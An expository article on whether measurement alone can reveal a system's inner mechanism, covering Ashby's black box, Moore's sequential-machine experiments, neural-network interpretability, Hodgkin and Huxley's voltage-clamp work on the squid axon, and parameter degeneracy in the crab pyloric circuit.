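# Black boxes: whether measurement alone can show how a system works inside

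## What a black box is and what it means to know its mechanism

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inside is hidden. The phrase comes from electrical engineering, where an engineer might have to work out the contents of a sealed case by applying voltages to some terminals and reading others. A physician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faces a similar problem, as does a psychologist watching a rat in a maze. Each has measurements and wants to know the mechanism, meaning the system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour. How much of the mechanism they can learn from measurements depends a good deal on what they can touch inside the system and what they already knew about it.

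### Ashby's sealed box

The classic treatment of the problem is a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication in animals and machines by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby (1956) assumes that the observer knows nothing about the box, which might have fallen from a flying saucer. The observer first decides which inputs to use and which outputs to read, which Ashby pictures as a row of levers and a row of dials. The observer then repeatedly sets the levers and notes the dials, producing a long log that pairs each input state with an output state. Skill makes no difference at this stage because the observer has no facts to guide the choice of inputs, so throwing a die is as good a way of choosing them as any other. Whatever anyone can learn from the box is a recoding of that log.

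The observer then searches the log for regularities, checking whether each combination of state and input is always followed by the same next state. If it is, the box is determinate, and the observer can reduce the log to a table giving the next state for each combination. If it isn't, the observer can look for a variable that the dials don't show (Ashby's example is a chemist whose results look erratic until he takes traces of chloride into account) or settle for regularities in the averages.

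The finished table specifies the mechanism, in Ashby's phrase, "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic when a one-to-one relabelling turns the table of one into the table of the other. His main illustration is a pair of devices. In one of them an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, while the wheel drags through a trough of liquid. In the other a voltage drives a coil, a resistor and a capacitor in series, and a meter adds up the current that has passed. Both obey the equation

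$$a\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} + b\frac{dz}{dt} + cz = w$$

where *w* is the input, suitably scaled, and *z* the output. For the wheel, *a* is its inertia, *b* the friction of the liquid and *c* the stiffness of the spring. For the circuit, *a* is the inductance of the coil, *b* the resistance and *c* the inverse of the capacitance. Match the numbers, cover the middle of both devices, and no sequence of inputs will ever show which is which.

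The phrase "up to an isomorphism" applies only to the states that the dials display, which are the ones the table covers. The observer knows those states apart from their labels, but the mechanism behind the dials can vary more. Ashby cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for the result that indefinitely many networks of relays can produce any given switching behaviour, and he concludes that behaviour does not fix the connections. Two boxes can therefore have the same table even if no relabelling would make their insides match.

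### Closed systems and opaque ones

People also use "black box" for systems whose insides are open to inspection. The usual example is an artificial neural network, which is made of many simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers reaching it, applies a fixed function, and passes the result to further units. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can read every number in the system and replay every step of its arithmetic. Yet Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer such networks, write that we do not understand how they work, even though people design the training. Engineers can specify how a network learns without knowing what it learns.

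A system of this sort is opaque, meaning that nobody can yet explain how it works even though every part can be inspected. A closed system is one that people lack the access to inspect, and a screwdriver or a password may be enough to open it. Even with full access, a system can remain opaque. A commercial model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window is closed to them and opaque to everyone, including its makers.

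Brains are somewhere in between. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses. When the voltage across its membrane rises far enough, it typically sends a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. An experimenter can put an electrode next to individual neurons, but in most animals cannot reach all of them at once. The brain is therefore partly closed, and the part experimenters can reach is still largely opaque.

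A claim to know a system's mechanism means little unless it specifies a level of detail, because someone can be right about one level and ignorant of another. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976) proposed that the central nervous system needs to be described at four nearly independent levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that implement the algorithm, and the hardware. David Marr later reduced these to the three now usually called "Marr's levels": the problem the system solves, the procedure and internal representations it uses, and the physical material in which it does so.

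### Behaviour, recording and intervention

Ashby's log contains only input-output behaviour. The observer both acts on the system and reads it from outside. Recording means measuring internal activity without changing it, for example with an electrode beside a neuron or a printout of a network's internal values as it runs. Intervention means setting, removing or stimulating an internal part and observing what follows.

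The question whether measurement alone can show how a system works is ambiguous because people differ on what counts as measurement. Nearly everyone would include recording, but usage is less settled when an experimenter silences a neuron and then reads the activity of its neighbours. The reading is surely a measurement, but the experimenter has also put the system into a condition it might never have entered by itself. The answer depends on whether such interventions count, as a very small example can show.

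### Two machines that no outside test can separate

Machine A stores one bit. It flips the bit when the input is 1, leaves it alone when the input is 0, and outputs the bit each time. Machine B counts the 1s it has received modulo 4, so the count runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. It stores the count as two bits, a high one and a low one, and outputs the low bit. Both machines start from zero.

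| Step | Input | A: stored bit | B: high and low bit | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 01 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree, and they would for any string of inputs, however long. Adding one to a binary count always flips its low bit, and so does the return from 3 (11) to 0 (00). The low bit of B therefore flips on exactly the inputs that flip the bit in A. Since the two bits start out equal, they stay equal. The machines are functionally equivalent, which means that they give the same output for every input in a stated set, here all strings of 0s and 1s. If the set contained only strings of limited length, a lookup table or a network with no feedback could also match both machines.

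Suppose someone can open the cases and read the memory cells. For a fair comparison, machine A also has a second cell, which is idle and stuck at 0. Both machines start at 00, and both hold 01 after one input of 1. After a second 1, machine A returns to 00 while machine B holds 10, so the recording distinguishes them.

Recording also has limits, and B shows one of them if the observer can read only the high bit. That bit seems erratic because, when it is 0 and the input is 1, whether it changes depends on the unseen low bit. The observer can make sense of the changes by counting the 1s that have already been input. Ashby described this situation with two observers of a single machine. One sees all the variables and explains the behaviour by the present state, while the other can't see one of the variables and has to attribute memory to the machine. He thought the two didn't really disagree,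 since they were talking about different systems.

Even a complete recording may not show which part of a machine drives its output. If machine B had a third cell that always held a copy of the low bit, the copy, the original and the output would be equal throughout the log. No number of recordings could then show which of the two cells drives the output. Forcing one cell briefly to the wrong value would show whether the output follows it. Interventions also show which parts have no effect on the output. Flipping the high bit by force never changes the output, but flipping the low bit changes every later output and the later course of the high bit. The low bit therefore influences the high bit, but the high bit does not influence the low bit.

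In Marr's terms, the two machines use different procedures to solve the same problem, reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Either machine could run on relays or transistors, and the output would not show which hardware or which procedure it used.

### Moore's experiments

The American mathematician Edward F. Moore worked out the general theory of such cases in 1956, in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (*Gedankenexperiment* is German for thought experiment). A sequential machine has a finite number of states. Its present state and the input determine its next state, and in Moore's version the present state alone determines the output. Machines A and B both fit this description. An experiment means feeding the machine a string of inputs and reading the outputs.

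Two states are indistinguishable when every string of inputs produces the same outputs from either one. Given any machine's table, a mechanical procedure can find such states. It first sorts the states by their output. It then splits any group whose members move into different groups on the same input, and repeats this until no group splits. For machine B, the sorting gives {00, 10} and {01, 11}. An input of 1 sends both members of each group into the other group, and an input of 0 leaves every state unchanged, so the procedure stops with these two groups of indistinguishable states. Treating each group as a single state gives machine A.

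That is the minimal machine. Moore proved that if inputs can take a machine from any state to any other, there is only one smallest machine with the same behaviour, apart from the names of its states. Ashby calls the relation between the full machine and the reduced one a homomorphism, meaning that several states are merged into one and the result is still a machine with a determinate table. He compares it with the rules for multiplying odd and even numbers. Odd times odd is odd, and even times anything is even. Someone who knows only these rules knows very little about multiplication, but what they know is complete in itself. Likewise, an observer of machine B who arrives at machine A has a true description that omits the high bit, because the outputs carry no information about it.

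So the minimal machine is the most that an outside observer can recover, and only under certain conditions. Without prior knowledge of the box, no finite experiment rules out every rival. For example, a box might behave like A unless the first twenty inputs after it is switched on match one particular string, in which case it jams. Such a box needs only about two dozen states, but a tester who doesn't know the string has 2<sup>20</sup> candidates to try, a little over a million. If the tester can restart the box and knows in advance that it has at most *n* states, a finite test is enough. The splitting procedure can be applied to the states of the box and machine A together, at most *n* + 2 of them. It begins with at least two groups and each round adds at least one, so it ends within *n* rounds. If no string of *n* inputs separates the two machines, then no string will. To compare A with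 a box of at most four states, such as B, the sixteen strings of four inputs are enough. But the bound on the number of states can't come from the log. It is a structural prior, knowledge about the parts of a system that somebody supplies before looking at the data.

Moore also showed that in some machines, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, yet no experiment can reveal which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a university text on the subject, gives this theorem. A machine with four states can meet both conditions, even though they seem contradictory.

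| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | S | R |
| Q | 0 | P | R |
| R | 0 | S | S |
| S | 1 | Q | Q |

Suppose the output is 0, so that the machine is in P, Q or R. If the observer's first input is 0, P and R both lead to S, and no later test can show which of the two the machine started in. If the first input is 1, P and Q both lead to R and can no longer be told apart either. The observer can choose only one first input, and either choice destroys some of the evidence about the starting state. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. The present state, however, is easy to learn. After a single input of 1, outputs of 0 then 0 mean that the machine is now in R, 0 then 1 mean S, and 1 then 0 mean Q.

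With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the observer could solve the problem by trying 0 on one copy and 1 on the other. An observer can copy a trained network and restart it as often as they like, but can't do that with an animal.

Training produces machines like B, counters with a spare bit, without anyone intending it. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back into the network at the next step, on machine A's task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. One network of 100 units was trained on every string of up to ten symbols and none longer. The networks that succeeded also answered correctly on strings far longer than those in their training, in tests on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

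Van Rossem and Saxe worked out what such a network had learned by treating the pattern of activity after each input string as a state, counting coinciding patterns as one state, and tracing which state led to which. The result was a finite machine with far more than the two states the task requires. When they merged the redundant states with a standard minimising algorithm, they got machine A. They attribute the extra states to training, which tends to pull together the patterns for strings that have the same future, but mostly when the strings are long, so the patterns for short strings often stay apart. All 103,460 pairs of patterns that merged during training agreed on all future outputs. They suggest that different animals may likewise learn different but equivalent versions of one algorithm, which anyone comparing recordings across animals would have to allow for. This is a conjecture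 about brains based on small artificial networks, though the logic of redundant states doesn't depend on what the machine is made of.

### When only one mechanism fits

Statisticians call a model identifiable when unlimited data from it would fix its parameters uniquely. Similarly, a mechanism is identifiable when it is the only candidate that fits the possible data, apart from harmless relabellings such as renumbering a network's units and moving their connections with them. Identifiability is always relative to a list of candidates and a kind of evidence. If the candidates are A and B, a recording of both bits identifies the mechanism, but input-output behaviour does not. If the candidates are two versions of B, one with the output wired to the low bit and the other with it wired to that bit's copy, identifying the mechanism requires an intervention.

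The problem can remain even when every part is visible and open to intervention. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 (machine A's task again, for strings of length two). They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of the network that might do the job alone, and many of them reproduced the output without error. For a given circuit, they found several consistent ways of reading its units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where forced changes to internal values had the effects that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test with a perfect score, each in more than one place.

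The weights were known exactly, but it remained undecided which simplified account of them, and in which location, should be called the mechanism. These accounts conflict, unlike the two for machine B, where "flips a bit" and "counts to four" are both true at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible only if they had the same goal and the same way of simplifying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes such results to overdetermination. A network can contain several distinct mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour, which makes a plausible explanation too easy to find. The paper also acknowledges that identifiability is so far only an analogy in this field, because nobody has yet framed explaining a network as a formal problem of statistical inference.

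One could reply that the tests were too lenient and that a stricter standard would have left only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria. They also discuss a more relaxed view, that an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do and let people control it. On that view, having several explanations may not matter much.

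## The squid giant axon: gates inferred from electrical currents

An action potential is the pulse that travels along an axon. Over a few thousandths of a second, the voltage inside the axon, relative to the fluid outside, swings from negative to positive and back. In the 1940s two Cambridge physiologists, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, set out to discover how the axon's membrane produces that swing. Nobody could see the membrane's parts, and even its thickness was unknown. But the squid has an axon about half a millimetre across, wide enough to fit a pair of wires down the middle.

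Physiologists knew that the inside of an axon is rich in potassium ions and poor in sodium ions, while seawater is the reverse. Both ions carry a positive charge. If the membrane lets through only one kind of ion, that ion leaks towards the side where it is scarcer until the resulting voltage stops the net flow. This voltage is the ion's equilibrium potential, about −77 mV for potassium and +50 mV for sodium. A resting axon sits at about −65 mV. The German physiologist Julius Bernstein had proposed that a resting membrane lets through only potassium and that an active one loses this selectivity, which would bring the voltage to about zero. Huxley (2002), in *From overshoot to voltage clamp*, recalls that in 1939 he and Hodgkin found that the inside of the fibre became positive. The recording refuted Bernstein's account of the active membrane. An inrush of sodium became the leading alternative,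 but the recording didn't establish it.

### Holding the voltage still

During an action potential, the voltage changes the permeability of the membrane, the permeability changes the flow of ions, and the flow changes the voltage. A wire inside the axon records the combined effect of this loop, which makes it hard to work out what each step contributes.

The voltage clamp breaks the loop by holding the membrane at a voltage the experimenter chooses. One wire inside the axon measures the voltage. An amplifier compares the reading with the chosen value and passes current through a second wire to cancel any difference. If positive ions flow in through the membrane, the amplifier removes an equal amount of charge, so its current continuously measures the current through the membrane. The wires extend for more than a centimetre and keep that whole length at one voltage, so no current runs along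 the fibre. After the first few hundredths of a millisecond, no current goes into charging the membrane either, so the measured current is due only to the flow of ions.

Brown (2022), in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers*, credits the amplifier to George Marmont and the first published records to Kenneth Cole. Hodgkin visited both men in Chicago in 1948. Cole used the same wire to measure voltage and pass current, which distorted the larger currents. Hodgkin used a separate wire for each.

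Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz used this equipment to record the currents at many voltages (*Measurement of current-voltage relations in the membrane of the giant axon*, 1952). When they raised the voltage by 65 mV from rest, current first flowed inwards, then reversed and flowed steadily outwards. When they lowered it by the same amount, they saw only a small, steady inward current.

The voltage clamp controls the axon's voltage, although its output looks like a recording. An unclamped axon never holds one voltage along a centimetre of its length while ions flow through the membrane. At a discussion meeting, Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that without the feedback amplifier, the inward current would have driven the voltage up about as fast as it rises in an action potential. Preventing this rise let them study how permeability changes with time at one fixed voltage, and then at another. They could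 have inferred much less from a recording of the unclamped voltage, because different mixtures of conductances can produce similar traces.

### Separating sodium from potassium

The clamp measures only the total current. To find the part that sodium carried, the experimenters intervened a second time, replacing the sodium in the seawater with choline, a positive ion that can't cross the membrane by sodium's route. The early inward current vanished at every voltage tested, while the later outward current kept its shape.

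They could also check this quantitatively, because a current carried by sodium should vanish at sodium's equilibrium potential and reverse beyond it. Reducing the sodium outside should lower that potential by 58 mV times the base-10 logarithm of the dilution factor, which is 58 mV for seawater with a tenth of its normal sodium and about 30 mV for seawater with 30 per cent. Brown reports that the measured shifts were close to the predictions.

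Subtracting the choline record from the normal one would not have given clean sodium currents, because removing all the sodium raised the electrical resistance of the seawater and distorted the measurements. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore compared normal seawater with seawater low in sodium, and made three assumptions. The potassium current is the same in both solutions. The sodium current has the same time course in both, but is smaller in low sodium by a constant factor *k*. And there is no potassium current until the sodium current has reached a third of its peak. If *I* is the total in normal seawater and *I′* the total in low sodium, then

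$$I = I_{Na} + I_K, \qquad I' = kI_{Na} + I_K, \qquad I_{Na} = \frac{I - I'}{1-k}$$

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the earliest currents are −100 in normal seawater and −25 in low sodium, where a minus sign means inward. Only sodium is flowing then, so *k* is 0.25. If the total currents a little later are +40 and +70, the sodium current in normal seawater is (40 − 70)/0.75 = −40, and the potassium current is 40 − (−40) = +80. The same calculation works for every moment of the record.

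The arithmetic shows only that a second component exists and doesn't depend on sodium outside the axon. Identifying it as a potassium current requires other evidence. According to Brown, Hodgkin found the most convincing evidence in studies of cuttlefish axons that used radioactive potassium to track the ion itself.

### From currents to n, m and h

Dividing each current by the difference between the voltage and that ion's equilibrium potential gives a conductance, a measure of how easily the ion crosses the membrane. After a step up in voltage, the potassium conductance rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off. When the voltage returns to rest, the conductance starts to fall immediately.

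Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, reproduced this with a variable *n*, which lies between 0 and 1 and obeys

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n$$

Here α<sub>n</sub> and β<sub>n</sub> are rates that depend only on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, *n* moves exponentially towards α<sub>n</sub>/(α<sub>n</sub> + β<sub>n</sub>), with time constant τ = 1/(α<sub>n</sub> + β<sub>n</sub>). Such a curve rises fastest at the start, so *n* alone can't produce a delay, but its fourth power can. If *n* starts at 0 and approaches 1, then *n* = 1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup>.

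| Time after the step | *n* | *n*<sup>4</sup> | Fifth power, time constant 0.9τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| τ | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2τ | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3τ | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 4τ | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

After half a time constant, *n* has covered 39 per cent of its rise but *n*<sup>4</sup> only 2 per cent. As *n* falls from 1 to 0, it follows e<sup>−t/τ</sup>, and its fourth power follows e<sup>−4t/τ</sup>, a plain exponential with no delay. This can be pictured as potassium crossing at a given site only when four independent particles are all in the right position, where *n* is the probability that each one is in position. All four must arrive before the path opens, but it closes as soon as one leaves.

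The last column shows that the curve is weak evidence for the number four, because a fifth power with a slightly shorter time constant never differs from the fourth power by more than 2.5 per cent of the final height. The fall doesn't distinguish them either, because five particles also give a plain exponential and the equations allow a different time constant at each voltage. Brown's guide gives the fourth power as the best fit, but Hodgkin and Huxley noted in the original paper that the measured conductance had more initial delay than their curves, and that a fifth or sixth power might have matched it better. They decided that the improvement wasn't worth the extra complication.

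Sodium needed two variables because its conductance rises and then falls while the voltage is still raised. The variable *m* describes the rise, or activation, and is cubed in the equation for the conductance. The variable *h* describes the later fall, or inactivation. *h* is the fraction of the sodium system still available, and it decreases when the voltage goes up. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *The dual effect of membrane potential on sodium conductance*, studied inactivation separately with pairs of voltage steps. They held the axon at a first voltage for a chosen time, then stepped to a second that normally evokes a large sodium current. Dividing the current that remained by the current evoked without the first step showed how much inactivation had developed. At rest *h* is about 0.6, so about 40% of the system is already inactivated.

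In modern sign conventions, the complete model for a stretch of membrane at uniform voltage is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I_{app} - \bar g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K n^4(V-E_K) - \bar g_L(V-E_L)$$

$$\tau_x\frac{dx}{dt} = x_\infty - x, \qquad \tau_x = \frac{1}{\alpha_x+\beta_x}, \qquad x_\infty = \alpha_x\tau_x$$

*V* is the voltage inside the axon relative to outside, *t* is time, *C* is the membrane's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), and *I*<sub>app</sub> is any current the experimenter applies. The three *ḡ* terms are the largest possible conductances for sodium, potassium and a small constant leak of other ions. Each *E* is the voltage at which the corresponding current is zero. In the second line, *x* stands for any of the three gating variables *n*, *m* and *h*. Its opening and closing rates, α<sub>x</sub> and β<sub>x</sub>, depend on *V*. At a given voltage, *x* settles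 to the value *x*<sub>∞</sub> with time constant τ<sub>x</sub>. Hodgkin and Huxley found the rates by fitting curves at each voltage and then choosing simple functions of *V* that passed through the results.

### What the fit could support

Without the clamp holding the voltage fixed, the equations produce an action potential. They also give a threshold, a period after each action potential in which a second stimulus has little or no effect, and small oscillations as the voltage settles. For one fibre, the calculated speed of the travelling pulse was 18.8 metres per second and the measured speed was 21.2. Huxley did the integration by hand, which according to Brown took about eight hours for a stationary action potential and three weeks for a travelling one. The calculated pulses were predictions, because all the constants came from clamp experiments and nobody adjusted them to fit the pulses.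 However, their peaks were too sharp, which Hodgkin and Huxley traced to the missing delay in the potassium conductance. The calculated exchange of potassium across the membrane was also too large, for reasons they could not satisfactorily explain.

Hodgkin and Huxley did not claim to have found the gates, writing that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". They thought that equations of a very different form could have described the clamp data equally well and would probably have predicted the axon's behaviour equally well too. They did consider it established that voltage-dependent changes in permeability to sodium and potassium are sufficient to explain the action potential. They therefore claimed to have explained the mechanism at the level of ionic currents, but not at the level of molecules.

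Their data did narrow the possible molecular mechanisms. They had started from the idea that a negatively charged carrier takes sodium ions across the membrane. Because the sodium current rises slowly, such carriers would have to produce a large outward current before any inward one, but the records showed no such outward current. The conductances also depend steeply on voltage. At room temperature, the distribution of a particle with a single charge changes by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) for every 25 mV, but the sodium conductance changes by that factor for every 4 mV, so whatever controls it must behave as though it carries about six charges.

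A charged part moving within the membrane produces a small electric current. Hodgkin and Huxley looked for this current in their records, found no sign of it, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the peak sodium current. They concluded that the sites where sodium crosses the membrane must be sparse, with many ions passing through each.

Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't tell from their records which of two mechanisms caused inactivation. The activating particles might themselves change after moving, so that activation leads to inactivation. Or a separate particle might block the path, whatever the activating particles are doing. They chose the second mechanism, with independent *m* and *h*, because it was simpler to apply to the results.

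### What later experiments confirmed and corrected

In 1973, Clay Armstrong and Francisco Bezanilla found the missing current. They suppressed the flow of ions through the squid axon's membrane and added together the responses to equal and opposite voltage steps, so that the ordinary charging current cancelled. A tiny outward current remained, and it began before the sodium path would have opened. This gating current is the movement of the charged parts that Hodgkin and Huxley had inferred from how steeply the conductance changed with voltage.

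Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann published the first recordings from single ion channels in living cells in 1976. They pressed a fine glass pipette against muscle membrane and measured the current through the patch under its tip. The channels they studied open in response to a chemical signal, but recordings from voltage-controlled sodium channels followed in 1980. In both cases the current jumps between closed and open levels. The smooth conductance of a whole axon is therefore the average of many channels switching at random, and *n*<sup>4</sup> makes sense as the fraction of potassium channels open at a given moment.

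The potassium channel also has four parts. Roderick MacKinnon showed this in 1991 by making cells assemble channels from a mixture of toxin-sensitive and toxin-resistant subunits and measuring how they responded to the toxin. Atomic structures later confirmed the arrangement, and each subunit of a voltage-controlled channel has its own voltage sensor. A fifth or sixth power had fitted the data somewhat better than the fourth, so the fourth power did not really predict this result. In 1960 Cole and John Moore held squid axons at very negative voltages before the step, which lengthened the delay so much that they needed a 25th power to fit it. Later work on the channel explains why a model of four independent parts with one step each was too simple. Each subunit goes through more than one change before the channel opens, and the final opening involves all four together.

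Treating inactivation (*h*) as independent of activation was a more serious mistake. If the two were independent, inactivation would start as soon as the voltage stepped up. In 1977 Bezanilla and Armstrong found that it starts after a lag, as though most channels have to move towards opening first. They also found that inactivation temporarily traps much of the gating charge, which links the two processes physically. In 1983 Richard Aldrich, David Corey and Charles Stevens recorded single sodium channels in cells from a mouse nerve tumour. Once open, a channel inactivated quickly, at a rate that hardly depended on voltage. Much of the slow decline in the total current came from channels that had opened late. Much of the voltage dependence that the 1952 equations assign to *h* therefore seems to belong to activation, at least in those cells. Hodgkin and Huxley had considered two arrangements,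 and the one they set aside for convenience was closer to the truth. However, *m*<sup>3</sup>*h* describes the currents well enough that people still use it.

### Can a trained network find the gates?

Hodgkin and Huxley had to invent their hidden variables. In a September 2026 preprint, *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai asked whether machine learning could find those variables from the same kind of evidence. They used data simulated from the 1952 equations, so the correct answer was the equations themselves, including the assumption that the gates act independently, which is not true of real sodium channels.

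Zang and colleagues generated 2,600 trajectories and used 2,080 for training, 260 for validation and 260 for testing. Some used current clamp, in which the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage, and the rest used voltage clamp, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current. The model received 15 milliseconds of current and voltage and had to predict the next 20. The researchers withheld the values of *n*, *m* and *h*, and the number of gates, until training and model selection were over.

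The learner's design still built in a large part of what Hodgkin and Huxley had to think up. This structural prior required hidden variables between 0 and 1 that relax at voltage-dependent rates, with currents made from products of powers of those variables.

The number of hidden variables was inferred from the results, not fixed in advance. On a scale where 1 equals the ordinary variation of the signal, the average prediction error fell from 0.632 with one hidden variable to 0.552 with two and 0.455 with three. With three, the differences between training runs also nearly vanished. Adding more variables reduced the error only gradually, to 0.395 with six. These results suggest three hidden variables, which matches the three gates in the simulated axon.

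To see whether the hidden variables contained the gates, Zang and colleagues fitted a function that predicted the true *n*, *m* and *h* from the model's variables and the voltage. They scored it with *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. With three hidden variables, the score was 0.995 on fresh trajectories from the kinds of experiment used in training, but only 0.378 on new kinds of experiment, such as slow voltage ramps. Models with more variables than the axon has gates did better on the new kinds of experiment, reaching 0.841 with six.

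Reading off the gates in this way recovers the states, the value of each hidden variable at each moment. Recovering the dynamics means finding the rule by which each variable changes. Zang and colleagues tested the rule by converting the model's predicted changes into changes in *n*, *m* and *h*, and comparing these with the true equations at the same points. The results for *m*, the fastest gate, under voltage clamp were as follows.

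| Hidden variables | *R*<sup>2</sup> for the value of *m* | *R*<sup>2</sup> for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

A model can score so well on one column and so badly on the other because *m* responds quickly to voltage. Its time constant in the simulations was at most half a millisecond, so for most of the record *m* has already settled at the value that goes with the present voltage and can be estimated from that voltage without knowing its history. The commanded voltage gave an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.976 even without the model's hidden variables.

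The equations also magnify small errors in a fast variable. An error in *m* causes an error in its rate of change equal in size to the original error divided by the time constant τ<sub>m</sub>. If *m* is off by 0.01, its rate of change is off by 0.2 per millisecond when τ<sub>m</sub> is 0.05 milliseconds, but by only 0.002 per millisecond when τ<sub>m</sub> is 5 milliseconds. The learned rule introduces a second error, which can add to the first or partly cancel it. Where τ<sub>m</sub> was below about 0.16 milliseconds, the learned changes in *m* had almost no correlation with the true ones.

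To check that the test could be passed, Zang and colleagues disguised the true gates with known reversible formulas and put them through the same procedure. The rate of change of *m* scored 0.995 with one disguise and 0.970 with another. The failure also occurred in a network without the built-in gate structure. This general-purpose sequence model, the best predictor among the networks they compared, scored 0.993 for the value of *m* but 0.406 for an estimate of its rate of change.

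Another comparison on the role of intervention used two versions of an equation-finding model, only one of which received the experimenter's command as an input to its equations. Both decoded the gates about equally well under new kinds of experiment. Under voltage clamp, however, the version with the command scored 0.628 for predicting how its own hidden variables changed, while the other scored −0.124, worse than guessing the average.

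None of these models predicted the axon perfectly, which limits what can be concluded from them. Under current clamp, where the voltage is free to spike, the three-variable model produced the right number of spikes in only 32 per cent of the test windows. Its wrong rule for *m* might be part of the reason, and a model that predicted perfectly might have needed a better rule. But the score of 0.992 for *m* would not, on its own, have revealed that the rule was wrong.

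## The crab's stomach rhythm: one output from many sets of parameters

Equations like those for the squid axon also describe other neurons, with different values for the maximal conductances. A circuit of several neurons has dozens of these values, plus the strengths of the synapses between the cells. Experimenters can rarely measure all of them in one animal, so modellers often choose values that make the model's output match a recording. A match is good evidence for the chosen values only if few other choices would match equally well. Neuroscientists have studied this problem most thoroughly in a small group of neurons that moves part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters.

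### A circuit with known wiring

The neurons belong to the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells. Its pyloric circuit drives the pylorus, one region of the stomach. The circuit's pacemaker consists of one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD). Electrical connections between these cells make them fire bursts of action potentials at almost the same time. The pacemaker drives one lateral pyloric neuron (LP) and several pyloric neurons (PY).

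The pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, so each pacemaker burst silences both types of follower, which then fire on the rebound as the inhibition wears off. LP recovers sooner than PY, so the bursts come in the order PD, LP, PY, and the next pacemaker burst starts the cycle again. The order depends partly on the fast synapses from AB dominating at LP and the slow synapses from PD dominating at PY. LP and PY also inhibit each other, and LP inhibits the PD neurons.

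Physiologists had already worked out the circuit's wiring, and they can find the same neurons in every animal. The output is also simple enough to describe with a few timings. If many different models of the circuit produce the right rhythm, it can't be because the wiring is unknown.

### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simplified the circuit to three model neurons, one for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells. Each had eight membrane conductances. From an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five pacemakers, five LPs and six PYs that behaved like the real cells in isolation. These models differed only in how much of each conductance they had. Sodium conductance, for example, varied fourfold among the pacemakers and fivefold among the PYs.

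Seven synapses connected the three neurons. Each could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. At 0 nS the synapse is absent, and at 100 nS it practically determines the receiving cell's voltage. With 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses, there were 20,250,000 possible circuits. Prinz and colleagues simulated them all, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

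They first checked the order of the bursts. LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped, with a gap between the end of the pacemaker's burst and the start of LP's. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. For the cycle length, that meant between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

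| Requirement | Circuits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Correct order of bursts, with the gap | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the 452,516 circuits that passed. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nS. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1 per cent of these circuits. In one pair of circuits with very similar voltage traces, all the conductances that Prinz and colleagues plotted differed by at least a factor of three.

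The lobsters' range is fairly wide, so the researchers also tried a stricter test. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and searched for others within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, and most synapses still varied over their full range. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when different sets of parameters produce similar output.

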